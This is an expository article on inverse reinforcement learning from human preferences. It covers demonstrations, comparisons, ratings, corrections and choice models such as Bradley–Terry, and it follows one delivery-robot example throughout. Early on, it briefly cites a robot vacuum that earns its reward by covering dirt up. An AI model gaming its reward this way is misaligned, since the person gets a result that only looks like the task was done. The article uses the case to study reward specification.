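# Inverse reinforcement learning from preferences: recovering utility functions from choices

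## Inferring what someone wants from what they choose

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out what an agent or a person wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, which is a number for each thing the agent may do, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and infers the reward. One branch of the subject works from choices. Someone picks the better of two behaviours, ranks several, or grades one, and an algorithm looks for a numeric function that accounts for the answers.

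Inverse reinforcement learning exists because reward functions are hard to write. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use highway driving as an example. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and well away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. A reward function has to put an exact weight on each of these, and Abbeel and Ng admit that, although they drive competently, they could not specify the weights with any confidence. A badly specified reward can also cause serious problems. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, describe a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera shows no dirt, so it can earn the reward by covering the dirt up. They also mention cancer treatment,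 where a patient's death ought to count as infinitely bad. Infinite rewards break the standard algorithms, so designers use an arbitrary finite number instead.

### The decision process and its vocabulary

The formal setting is a Markov decision process without a reward function. It has a set of states (such as where a robot is and what it is carrying), a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these chances don't depend on anything earlier. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one.

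A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions from the start of a behaviour to its end, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, or a probability for each action. A reward function r gives a number to every single step, and with one in hand each trajectory has a return:

G(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The best policy is the one with the highest expected return. In the inverse problem, the reward function r is unknown, and the task is to find it or a function that can be used in its place.

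With little evidence, a search over every possible function of states and actions is unlikely to find the right reward, so the designer usually assumes that the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of a few chosen features. Features are measured properties of a step, such as parcels delivered or metres of rough ground crossed. The return is then a weighted sum of the feature totals along the trajectory, with the same weights w. Abbeel and Ng average those totals over the trajectories that a policy π produces and call the result its feature expectations, μ(π). The policy's expected return is w · μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected return whatever the weights are.

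Some of what people want can't be broken down into a reward for each step. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) imagine an agent who collects gold coins in a maze full of traps. His satisfaction is the logarithm of the number of coins if he gets out and zero if he does not. The coins therefore have no fixed value, since the tenth adds less than the second and none is worth anything unless he gets out. For this reason, and because estimates change as new answers come in, Wirth and colleagues use the term "utility function" for any numeric function learned to explain preferences, whether it scores steps, states or whole trajectories.

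### A delivery robot with three routes

For example, a delivery robot can take one of three routes. Its owner likes delivered parcels and dislikes the wear that rough ground causes, so her utility for a route is the number of parcels delivered minus c times the number of rough metres. The true value of c is 0.4, but the robot's designer knows only that it lies between 0 and 1.

| Route | Parcels | Rough metres | Utility | Utility at c = 0.4 |
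|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 3 − 6c | 0.6 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 − 2c | 1.2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

Each route is a trajectory with two features, parcels delivered and rough metres crossed, and rewards are not discounted. A step that delivers a parcel earns 1, and each rough metre subtracts c. Because the weight on parcels is fixed at 1, c is the number of parcels that would offset one rough metre. The best route is A if c is below 0.25, B if it is between 0.25 and 0.5, and C if it is above 0.5.

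### What demonstrations leave open

The classic version of the inverse problem comes from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000). The analyst assumes that an expert's policy is optimal and tries to find the reward function for which it is optimal. Ng and Russell characterised all the reward functions that meet this condition and found a great many. The most awkward is the reward that is zero everywhere, which fits any demonstration because it makes every behaviour equally good. Any other constant reward does the same. Suppose the robot's owner takes the controls and drives route B. If both feature weights are free, the weights 1 and −0.4 fit, as do 10 and −4, and 0 and 0. Fixing the parcel weight at 1 rules out the second and third pairs, but every c from 0.25 to 0.5 still fits.

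Ng and Russell proposed breaking ties among the rewards that fit by choosing one that separates the expert's policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. For the three routes, this means maximizing the gap between B and the next-best route. B beats A by 4c − 1 and C by 1 − 2c, and the smaller of these margins is largest when they are equal, at c = 1/3. The true value is 0.4, and the owner's driving gives no reason to choose 1/3 over the other values that fit. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis add that in some decision processes there is no such gap, because every action has an equally good alternative.

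Later methods mostly drop the assumption of a flawless expert. They assume a softmax demonstrator, who takes each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its long-run value, so bad actions are rare but possible. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replying to the view that the problem is always ill-posed, points out that this rules out a constant reward, because a softmax demonstrator with nothing to gain would act at random and real demonstrators do not. But the reward is still ambiguous. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that one can always set the reward of an action equal to the logarithm of the probability with which the demonstrator takes it. That reward fits any behaviour perfectly but adds no information to a record of the behaviour.

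A whole family of rewards can explain the same behaviour. Take any function h of the state, and add to each step's reward γ times the expected h of the next state, minus h of the current one. Over a long trajectory the added terms cancel in expectation, except for one that depends only on the starting state, so the ranking of policies is unchanged. Demonstrations under the original transition probabilities therefore cannot distinguish the two rewards. In an environment where the same actions lead to different states, the added terms, still computed with the original probabilities, no longer cancel, and the two rewards produce different behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a softmax demonstrator's reward can be recovered up to a constant from demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments or under two different discount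 factors.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Abbeel and Ng wanted a policy as good as the expert's and did not need to learn the reward. Their algorithm finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the margin is small. Some mixture of the collected policies then has nearly the expert's feature expectations, and so nearly the expert's value under any weights of bounded size. This is enough for a robot that will work in the place where it was taught, but much less useful to someone who wants to know c.

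Demonstrations also have practical faults. They generally require a skilled human operator, which is why *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats them as scarce and relies on changes to the environment that are easier to make, such as altering the friction or mass of an object. People do provide some demonstrations in the course of everyday life. Rawat and Rust describe a route-preference model for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, which its developers fitted to 110 million trips and which improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. But people don't operate many-jointed robots of non-human shape in everyday life, and there are some behaviours that nobody can demonstrate.

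Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, observe that data often come from several imperfect people who differ in skill, and that maximum-likelihood methods tend to give high reward to whatever those people do often, whether or not it is good. For example, an owner who drives route A out of habit will seem not to mind rough ground.

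### Asking for comparisons instead

A person who cannot perform a task may still recognise when it is done well. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) make this their main argument for comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The algorithm produces the behaviours, and the person only has to judge which is closer to what she wants. They also found that comparisons were easier for people to give than absolute scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning.

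Suppose the robot's owner sees routes A and B and prefers B. If her answer reflects her utility without error, then 2 − 2c > 3 − 6c, so 4c > 1 and c is above 0.25. She then prefers B to C, so 2 − 2c > 1 and c is below 0.5. Together, the two answers show that c is between 0.25 and 0.5, a range that includes the true value of 0.4.

Her drive along B gave the same interval, because a demonstration can be read as an implicit preference for the demonstrated behaviour over all others. Wirth and Fürnkranz read it this way in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a preliminary survey from 2013. But the designer can also ask about A and C, a pair in which neither route is the best. At c = 0.4 the owner prefers C, by 1 to 0.6, and her answer shows that c is above one third. A flawless demonstrator would not have driven either route, so no number of perfect demonstrations on this map could have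 shown this. A strict preference also rules out the zero reward, under which all routes are equally good.

A fixed set of demonstrations provides no feedback on behaviour the expert never showed, whereas a designer can ask a judge to compare any pair of trajectories. Wirth and colleagues argue from this that inverse reinforcement learning cannot improve on the expert's demonstrations. That is too strong as a general claim, because Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis had already modelled a demonstrator's errors and obtained policies that beat hers by her own preferences.

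A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, so learning a complicated utility function takes many comparisons. People also answer wrongly or inconsistently, so a practical method needs a choice model such as the Bradley–Terry model, in which a larger difference in utility makes a person more likely, but never certain, to choose the option with higher utility.

### Older relatives in economics and decision analysis

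Economists inferred wants from choices for decades before computer scientists did. In Paul Samuelson's 1938 theory of revealed preference, a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the first. The inequality c > 0.25 follows from the same reasoning, since the owner could have had A but chose B. Daniel McFadden's random utility models of the 1970s allowed for choices that look erratic to an observer, and John Rust extended them in 1987 to decisions made over time.

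Rawat and Rust show that this line of work and inverse reinforcement learning arrived at the same softmax formula from different premises. Economists assume that the chooser acts optimally on considerations the analyst cannot see, and so only appears random. Machine-learning researchers usually derive the formula by assuming that the agent values randomness in itself. They want to train an agent, while economists mostly want to predict what people would do under an untried policy, for instance if Denmark cut its very high tax on new cars.

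Decision analysts ask people about their preferences, a method called preference elicitation. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis write that it assumes events have at least a partial order of preference and that a person choosing among gambles takes the one with the highest expected utility. Learning from comparisons is closer to this tradition than to Samuelson's. The robot's owner buys nothing when she answers, so the evidence is what she says she prefers, which may differ from what she would do.

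### From 2011 to deep networks

In 2011, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis formally stated inverse reinforcement learning as a problem of preference elicitation, though they still inferred preferences from demonstrations. They placed one prior on reward functions and another on how closely the demonstrator follows her reward, then used random sampling to obtain a posterior over both. This let them estimate preferences accurately even when the demonstrator chose poorly by her own reward function.

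Learning from explicit comparisons developed in the same years under the name preference-based reinforcement learning. Riad Akrour and colleagues asked for preferences between whole trajectories, turned each answer into a linear constraint on feature weights, and searched for better policies with an evolutionary algorithm. Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues compared actions in a given state by running the policy onward from each. Aaron Wilson and colleagues compared short stretches of behaviour, though they simulated the answers in their experiments with their own statistical model. The problems were small. Christiano and colleagues describe Akrour's as having at most four degrees of freedom or a small discrete set of states, with hand-coded features.

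In 2017 Christiano and colleagues replaced the hand-coded features with deep neural networks. One network chose actions while another predicted reward. People compared video segments one to two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per comparison. Each simulated robotics task used 700 comparisons, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Developers later applied the method to language models, using pairs of written answers instead of video, and it became a standard stage in training chatbots.

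Researchers have since begun to combine demonstrations with comparisons. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) use both to learn a numerical definition of each value and how much weight each agent gives it. One of their test cases is route choice on a road network modelled on Shanghai's.

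The work follows a fairly settled order. The designer first chooses what kind of feedback to ask for and a model of how people turn utility into answers, then fits a utility function. If the answers concern whole trajectories, she must divide each verdict among the steps. A single fitted function doesn't show how much the answers leave open, so she then computes the feasible set, which contains every function that fits. After the robot owner's first two answers, this set is the interval from 0.25 to 0.5. The robot must act before the interval shrinks to a point, so the designer needs a rule for choosing a policy under the remaining uncertainty and a way to choose the next question. Finally, she checks the recovered function.

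## The kinds of feedback and the constraint each one gives

Each answer a person gives rules out the utility functions U that disagree with it. When the robot's owner preferred route B to route A, she ruled out every c below 0.25. She could also have ranked all three routes, scored one of them, or pushed the robot onto another path. Each of these would have ruled out different values of c and taken a different amount of effort. Taken at face value, each kind of answer gives an equality or inequality that U must satisfy. In practice, a choice model makes functions that violate this constraint less likely instead of ruling them out.

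### Actions, states and trajectories

Wirth and colleagues sort preferences by what the person compares. An action preference is between two actions in the same state, such as turning left or right at a fork. A state preference is between two situations the agent might be in, and a trajectory preference is between two whole behaviours.

Action preferences leave the algorithm very little to work out. When a person names the best action in a state, she gives the policy for that state, so the algorithm only has to fill in the states she didn't judge. However, she has to foresee where each action leads. With state preferences, she doesn't have to compare individual actions, but she must still foresee how things will go from each state. State preferences are more informative than action preferences because they relate distant parts of the environment to one another, though the algorithm needs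 to know the transition probabilities to derive a policy from them. Trajectory preferences are the easiest for the person to give, because she can already see the outcomes. The algorithm then has to work out which steps led to her preference, which is the temporal credit assignment problem.

Preferences between actions or states are also ambiguous, because the person may be judging the immediate step or everything that follows from it. Suppose the track forks outside the depot. The left branch starts with a rough metre and leads onto route A, while the right branch is smooth and leads onto route C. An owner with c = 0.1 wants route A, which is worth 2.4 to her, compared with 1 for C. Asked which turning is better, she may think only of the next metre and say the right one. A designer who treats her answer as a comparison of the routes will conclude that c is at least 1/3, and the robot will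 leave two parcels undelivered.

Short-term answers are hard to use even when the designer knows that they are short-term, because each holds only for its own state. The owner could say at every fork in town that smooth ground is better than rough ground without revealing how many metres of rough ground a parcel is worth. Short-term preferences between states leave open whether one visit to an excellent state is better than many visits to a fairly good one. Wirth and colleagues conclude that long-term judgements are preferable, but these depend on what the agent does afterwards, and nobody yet knows the best policy. Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues avoided this difficulty by running a supplied policy onward from each action.

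Formally, action and state preferences reduce to trajectory preferences if one-step trajectories are allowed. Preferring action a₁ to a₂ in state s is the same as preferring the trajectory {s, a₁} to {s, a₂}. Preferring state s₁ to s₂ means preferring the best action in s₁ to every action available in s₂. For each action a₂ available in s₂, this gives a preference for {s₁, π\*(s₁)} over {s₂, a₂}, where π\* is the optimal policy.

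The reduction doesn't remove the ambiguity. The return of a one-step trajectory is its immediate reward, so to express a long-term preference, U has to score the step by its long-run value Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. For states, the reduction also refers to π\*, the policy the designer is trying to find, and it produces trajectories with different starting points. Wirth and colleagues warn that a preference between such trajectories may reflect the starting situation and not the behaviour. In 2017 they knew of no algorithm that could deal with this.

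### Rankings and grades

A ranking of k trajectories gives k − 1 inequalities between neighbours, and these imply all k(k − 1)/2 pairwise preferences. If the owner ranks the routes B, C, A, then 2 − 2c ≥ 1 ≥ 3 − 6c, so c is between 1/3 and 1/2. Comparing each of the three pairs separately would give the same range. Wirth and colleagues caution that people may not be able to reliably convey the extra information in a ranking.

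A numeric score gives a much stronger constraint if it means what the designer thinks it means. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats it as an equality, U(τ) = g. If the owner gives route B a score of 1.2, then 2 − 2c = 1.2 and c = 0.4. But if she rounds her score to 1, the same calculation gives c = 0.5, and the robot will wrongly treat B and C as equally good. The equality also requires her to score in units of parcels.

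An ordinal grade such as "good" or "bad" puts U(τ) in an interval between two thresholds. If "good" means a utility of at least 1, a good grade for route B shows that c is at most 0.5. The thresholds are usually unknown, so the designer must estimate them too.

Grades yield preferences, because a trajectory with a higher grade must be at least as good as one with a lower grade, but preferences alone do not determine grades. At c = 0.4, routes B, C and A have utilities of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.6. Subtracting 2 from each leaves the owner's preferences unchanged, but if she calls a route good when its utility is above zero, all three change from good to bad. The designer cannot distinguish the two cases from any number of comparisons unless he or she has fixed the zero point in advance. Grades do not determine every preference either, because two trajectories with the same grade yield no preference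 between them.

People can grade single steps too. Weng (2017), in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*, considers a designer who knows the order of the grades but not their values, say x₁ < x₂ < x₃ for a bad, a fair and a good step. For each trajectory, count all the steps, then the steps that are fair or better, then the good ones. Without discounting, the return is

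x₁ × (all steps) + (x₂ − x₁) × (fair or better) + (x₃ − x₂) × (good).

Both differences are positive, so among trajectories of equal length, one whose counts are all at least as high as another's is at least as good, whatever the exact values of the grades. For example, a trip with three good steps, one fair and one bad is better than a trip with two good, two fair and one bad. But the order of the grades doesn't determine whether a trip with three good steps and two bad ones is better than that second trip. It is better only if the gap between fair and good is wider than the gap between bad and fair.

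### Ratings against comparisons

A comparison cannot show that both options are bad, so White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked people to rate one short clip at a time. Their method predicts a return for each clip, rescales the predictions to run from 0 to 1, and divides that range into one interval per rating. It sets the boundaries so that the number of clips in each interval matches the number the person gave that rating, which allows for harsh and lenient judges. Because of the rescaling, though, adding a constant to every predicted return doesn't change the predicted ratings, so the fitted function has no absolute zero even though the ratings carry information about absolute quality.

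Twenty people without expertise each tried both ratings and comparisons with one of three simulated robots, spending 30 minutes on each method in random order. They gave about 14.0 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. The ratings had only two classes, so a rating, like a comparison, carried at most one bit, and the advantage of ratings here was speed. On average, participants also found rating less demanding and less discouraging, though they liked the two methods equally.

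The evidence that ratings led to better behaviour is weaker. With seven participants per task, ratings did about as well as comparisons for a running robot and as well or better for a swimming one. Ratings did better on both tasks when White and colleagues kept only the three best participants per task, but selecting people by their results makes that comparison less convincing. In a separate test judged by one of the researchers, three to seven rating classes worked better than two or eight. With simulated judges, more classes improved results for a walking robot but worsened them for a four-legged one.

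Ratings also don't distinguish between clips in the same class, and most clips may end up in one class as the policy improves. White and colleagues suggest using ratings for fast early learning and comparisons for later refinement.

### Ties and "cannot compare"

A tie gives the equality U(τ₁) = U(τ₂). But people don't notice very small differences, so it is safer to assume only that the two utilities are within some margin ε. Suppose the owner cannot notice a difference of less than a quarter of a parcel. If she calls B and C equal, then |1 − 2c| ≤ 0.25, so c is between 0.375 and 0.625.

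A single utility function cannot represent the answer "cannot compare", because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Designers have usually discarded such answers as errors, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that a person may have a good reason for refusing to choose. They cite experiments in which people who were allowed to defer a decision chose more consistently than people who had to choose.

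One model gives each trajectory several utilities, one per objective, such as speed and safety. One trajectory dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Two trajectories are incomparable if each is better on some objective. A person comparing two trajectories can answer "better", "worse", "equal" or "cannot compare". The odds of "better" against "worse" depend on the differences in utility between the two trajectories, summed over the objectives. "Cannot compare" becomes more likely as those differences diverge.

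How much the answers reveal depends on the number of objectives. If the compared pairs are varied enough, unlimited answers determine the sum of the objectives up to an additive constant. With two objectives, they also determine each objective, except for which is which and a scale factor for how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives would produce the same answers. Drago and colleagues illustrated this on a five-by-five grid with 5,000 simulated comparisons per run. With two objectives, the method recovered the reward for reaching a target almost exactly, but only the general shape of the reward for staying near the top row. When they added a penalty for being next to obstacles, part of the penalty appeared in the other two recovered objectives.

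The method requires the designer to know the number of objectives. It treats every "cannot compare" as a conflict between objectives, so it will be wrong when an owner gives that answer because the video was blurred. It can also fail to reveal trade-offs. For any two of the robot's three routes, one delivers more parcels and the other crosses less rough ground. An owner who answers "cannot compare" unless one route dominates will give that answer for every pair, and the designer will learn nothing about c.

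Others assume that the person has already settled the trade-off. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) models her as applying a hidden weighting of the objectives, so she can always name the better option. For the robot's owner, that weighting is c. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) ranks the objectives by priority, and a lower one matters only when the person is indifferent on all the higher ones. An owner who puts parcels first always wants route A. A very small c would predict the same choice on this map, but any fixed positive c predicts the wrong choice on a map where an extra parcel requires crossing enough rough ground.

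### Corrections, demonstrations and other implicit choices

People also reveal preferences without answering any question. They show the robot what to do, push its arm aside or switch it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give one formal account of all these behaviours. The person picks an option o\* from a set O, which may be explicit, like two clips on a screen, or implicit, like everything she could have done instead. A grounding function ψ translates each option into robot behaviour, because U is defined for trajectories and not for words or shoves. A person who chooses without error then gives the constraint

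U(ψ(o\*)) ≥ U(ψ(o)) for every option o in O.

In a comparison, O contains two trajectories and ψ leaves them unchanged. In a demonstration, O contains every trajectory the person could have shown.

In a correction, the person pushes the robot at one moment, and the grounding ψ bends the rest of its path smoothly to fit while keeping the two ends in place. The set O contains every push she could have made, so the corrected path must be at least as good as any other path she could have produced. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* uses a weaker constraint, requiring only that the corrected path be at least as good as the original. Jeon and colleagues treat that as a separate kind of feedback, called improvement.

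Suppose the robot is on route A and the owner pushes it onto route B. Under the weaker of these two constraints, c is at least 0.25. If she could just as easily have pushed it onto route C, c is also at most 0.5. But an owner with c = 0.6, who prefers C, would also push the robot onto B if only B were within reach. A designer who wrongly included C in her options would then rule out the true value of c. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which arises because nobody observes an implicit set directly.

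When the owner switches the robot off, she chooses to stop it where it is rather than let it carry on. Suppose route A follows route B and then crosses four more rough metres to a third parcel. If she switches the robot off before that last stretch, she shows that 2 − 2c ≥ 3 − 6c, the same inequality as when she prefers B to A.

When the feedback is an instruction, the options are the things the person might have said. A robot that stands still obeys "do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. The state of a room can also count as a choice. If a carpet on the shortest path is spotless, people have presumably been walking around it, so the robot should too.

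Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people praised or punished a robot relative to what they expected of it, rather than on a fixed scale. Praise then means only that the robot did at least as well as the person expected. This is a problem for ratings as well. If a judge's expectations rise as the robot improves, she may come to call a clip bad that she would have called good earlier in the session.

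The table gives the constraint for each main kind of feedback, with an example from the delivery robot. V(s) is the long-run value of being in state s. The action and state examples assume long-term judgements. All the answers are consistent with the owner's true value of 0.4.

| Feedback | Constraint | Example | Values of c that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action preference | Q(s, a₁) ≥ Q(s, a₂) | At a fork, the turning for B over the one for A | At least 0.25 |
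| State preference | V(s₁) ≥ V(s₂) | Being at the start of C over being at the start of A | At least 1/3 |
| Trajectory preference | U(τ₁) ≥ U(τ₂) | B over A | At least 0.25 |
| Ranking | U(τ₁) ≥ U(τ₂) ≥ … ≥ U(τₖ) | B, then C, then A | 1/3 to 0.5 |
| Numeric score | U(τ) = g | B scores 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Ordinal grade | lower threshold ≤ U(τ) ≤ upper threshold | B is "good", meaning at least 1 | At most 0.5 |
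| Tie | \|U(τ₁) − U(τ₂)\| ≤ ε | B and C are equal to within 0.25 | 0.375 to 0.625 |
| Cannot compare | Each trajectory is better on at least one objective | A and B | Any |
| Correction | U(corrected) ≥ U(any other reachable path) | Pushed from A to B, with C in reach | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Improvement | U(improved) ≥ U(original) | B in place of A | At least 0.25 |
| Switching off | U(stopping) ≥ U(carrying on) | Stopped before the last stretch of A | At least 0.25 |
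| Demonstration | U(demonstrated) ≥ U(τ) for every τ | The owner drives B | 0.25 to 0.5 |

### Choosing and combining kinds of feedback

Because every kind of feedback constrains the same U, a designer can combine several kinds and keep only the functions that satisfy all the constraints. Jeon and colleagues tested one such mixture in eight simulated grid worlds of 25 by 25 cells, four for collecting feedback and four for testing. The reward was a weighted sum of three colour values in each cell. One algorithm collected only demonstrations, another collected only comparisons, and a third selected in each round whichever kind was predicted to narrow the candidates most. Jeon and colleagues ran each algorithm for 10 rounds and averaged the results over 50 different true rewards.

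Demonstrations removed many candidate rewards in the first rounds and then added little. Comparisons removed them more slowly but eventually narrowed the set further. The algorithm with access to both used demonstrations early and comparisons later. It ended with fewer candidates than demonstrations alone and lower regret, meaning the utility lost in the test worlds by acting on a remaining candidate instead of the true reward. It also needed fewer rounds than comparisons alone. The simulated person made no mistakes, and each demonstration or comparison counted as one round, although a real demonstration usually takes much longer. If demonstrations do take much longer, the switch to comparisons should come sooner.

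Demonstrations are therefore a good start when someone can perform the task well. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) add in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the person must also want the machine to behave as she does. People often want something different. A fast driver, for example, may prefer a cautious car, and she can express that preference through comparisons.

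Action preferences suit an expert who can foresee the consequences of each option. Trajectory comparisons are safer when the judge can only recognise a good result. They also help once the robot is competent and the remaining differences are small. Ratings suit the early stages better, when quality varies widely and the designer wants many quick answers. A numeric score is worth asking for if the person already thinks in a natural unit such as money or parcels. "Cannot compare" should be an option if nobody has settled how to trade the objectives against each other. But an owner who knows what a parcel is worth to her will reveal more if she has to choose.

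Corrections are useful once the robot is in service and nearly right. In another example from Jeon and colleagues, a designer teaches a robot arm to balance efficient movement against its distance from a table and from a person. She starts with a hand-written reward that works in two training environments. Many of the 1,371 candidate weightings also fit that behaviour, but some of them bring the arm too close to the person in new environments. She then corrects one of the arm's paths and answers one comparison question. All the remaining weightings produce the right path in the two training environments and in two new ones.

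## Models of how people choose, and what their choices can reveal

The constraints in the table above hold exactly only if people answer without error. The robot's owner may prefer route B but answer A because she misread a clip or because the two routes are worth nearly the same to her. A choice model gives the probability of each answer for any given utility function. To specify this model, a designer has to decide what quantity the person compares, such as the utility of a whole trip, and how a difference in that quantity affects her answer. A mistake in either decision can produce the wrong utility function. The choice model also limits what the answers can reveal, however many the designer collects.

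### From a difference in utility to an answer

In the error-free model, the person picks the option with the higher utility every time and picks at random when the two are equal. The probability that she prefers τ₁ to τ₂ is then

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 if U(τ₁) > U(τ₂), ½ if U(τ₁) = U(τ₂), and 0 otherwise.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that a person's impression of an option varies from one occasion to the next. In the simplest version of his model, she perceives the utility of each option plus a separate, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, and picks whichever seems larger. The difference between two such errors has standard deviation σ√2, so

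P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = Φ((U(τ₁) − U(τ₂)) / (σ√2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

The Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic curve instead of the normal one:

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(τ₁) − U(τ₂)))).

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the Bradley-Terry model in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s. The number β sets how closely a person's choices follow utility. When β is zero, she chooses at random, and when it is very high, she almost always chooses the option with higher utility. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every utility, so designers usually set it to 1. The difference in utility between two options is then the logarithm of the odds that she chooses the first over the second. Chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

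The Bradley–Terry model can also describe someone whose impressions vary. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it as a special case of a model in which each option receives a random score and the higher score wins. Replacing Thurstone's normal errors with errors from a skewed distribution called the Gumbel is one way to obtain it. The resulting logistic curve has almost the same shape as Thurstone's, and most designers choose it because it is easier to work with.

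### What her errors reveal

Suppose the owner follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 and c = 0.4. Route B is worth 0.6 more to her than A, so she chooses B over A with probability 0.646. B is worth 0.2 more to her than C, so she chooses B over C with probability 0.550.

The designer asks both questions many times and observes these frequencies, without knowing either of her weights. Call the value of a parcel p and the cost of a rough metre m. Route B delivers one parcel fewer than A and avoids four rough metres. It delivers one parcel more than C and crosses two more rough metres. Taking the log-odds of the two frequencies gives

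4m − p = ln(0.646 / 0.354) = 0.6

p − 2m = ln(0.550 / 0.450) = 0.2

Adding the equations gives 2m = 0.8, so m = 0.4 and p = 1, which are her true weights. If the designer doesn't know β, the equations give βm and βp instead, but their ratio, c, is still 0.4.

An owner who never made mistakes would choose B every time, so the designer could learn only that c is between 0.25 and 0.5, however often they repeated the questions. Asking about A and C as well would raise the lower bound only to 1/3.

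*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares known choice probabilities with bare preferences in terms of the feasible set, the set of rewards consistent with the data. A known Bradley–Terry probability restricts the reward with an equality, while a bare preference restricts it only with an inequality. When the feasible set contains more than the true reward, the reward is only partially identifiable.

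The equalities require accurate frequencies. After 100 answers about B and C, the standard error of the observed frequency is about 5 percentage points, as large as the gap between 0.550 and the 0.5 expected from random choice. In practice, designers seldom ask one question so often and instead estimate the weights from many different pairs at once.

### The sum of rewards or the regret

People often judge short segments because whole trajectories take too long to watch. With segments, it is less obvious what they compare. Christiano and colleagues, and most researchers after them, assumed that people compare partial return, the sum of the rewards within each segment.

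Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare regret instead. Let V\*(s) and Q\*(s, a) be the long-run values of a state and an action under the best policy. The regret of a segment σ adds up what each action gives away:

regret(σ) = Σₜ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)].

If every action has a certain outcome, the values of the states in the middle cancel and this becomes

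regret(σ) = V\*(first state) − [partial return + V\*(last state)].

The term before the bracket is the most reward the agent could have earned from the start of the segment. The bracket is the most it can end up with if it first behaves as the segment shows. The regret model passes the difference in regret between two segments through the same logistic curve, so it predicts that people tend to choose the segment with less regret.

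The two models can give different probabilities for the delivery robot's clips. Suppose route B's two rough metres come before its parcels, and the robot cannot change route once it has set out. One clip shows it crossing those two metres, the other shows it rolling along the smooth start of route C, and neither includes a delivery. At c = 0.4 the partial returns are −0.8 and 0, so the partial return model gives the clip of B a probability of 0.310. But B is the best route, so its clip has no regret, while the clip of C has a regret of 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. The regret model therefore gives the clip of B a probability of 0.550, the same as for the complete routes.

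If the owner answers by regret but the designer assumes partial return, the designer will conclude that −2c = 0.2, and so that the owner slightly enjoys rough ground. The two models give the same probabilities only in special cases, such as when the task involves no chance and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. The calculation with whole routes therefore holds under either model.

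The partial-return and regret models also differ when outcomes depend on chance. Someone who compares partial returns prefers buying a winning lottery ticket to buying none, while someone who compares regret prefers not buying one, even if it wins, because buying it was a poor decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and the question they are asked.

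### Which model describes people better

To compare the models, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants learned a game in which a van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars and hitting a sheep costs 50 dollars, and either ends the trip. Each move costs 1 dollar, or 2 dollars on brick, and some cells contain a coin worth 1 dollar or a roadblock that costs 1 dollar. Because the researchers had taught participants these amounts, the researchers knew the reward function behind the answers. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, and most segments were three moves long.

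The researchers excluded 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. The other 50 gave 1,812 preferences. These people understood the game well, which suits a model that assumes they can recognise a good decision.

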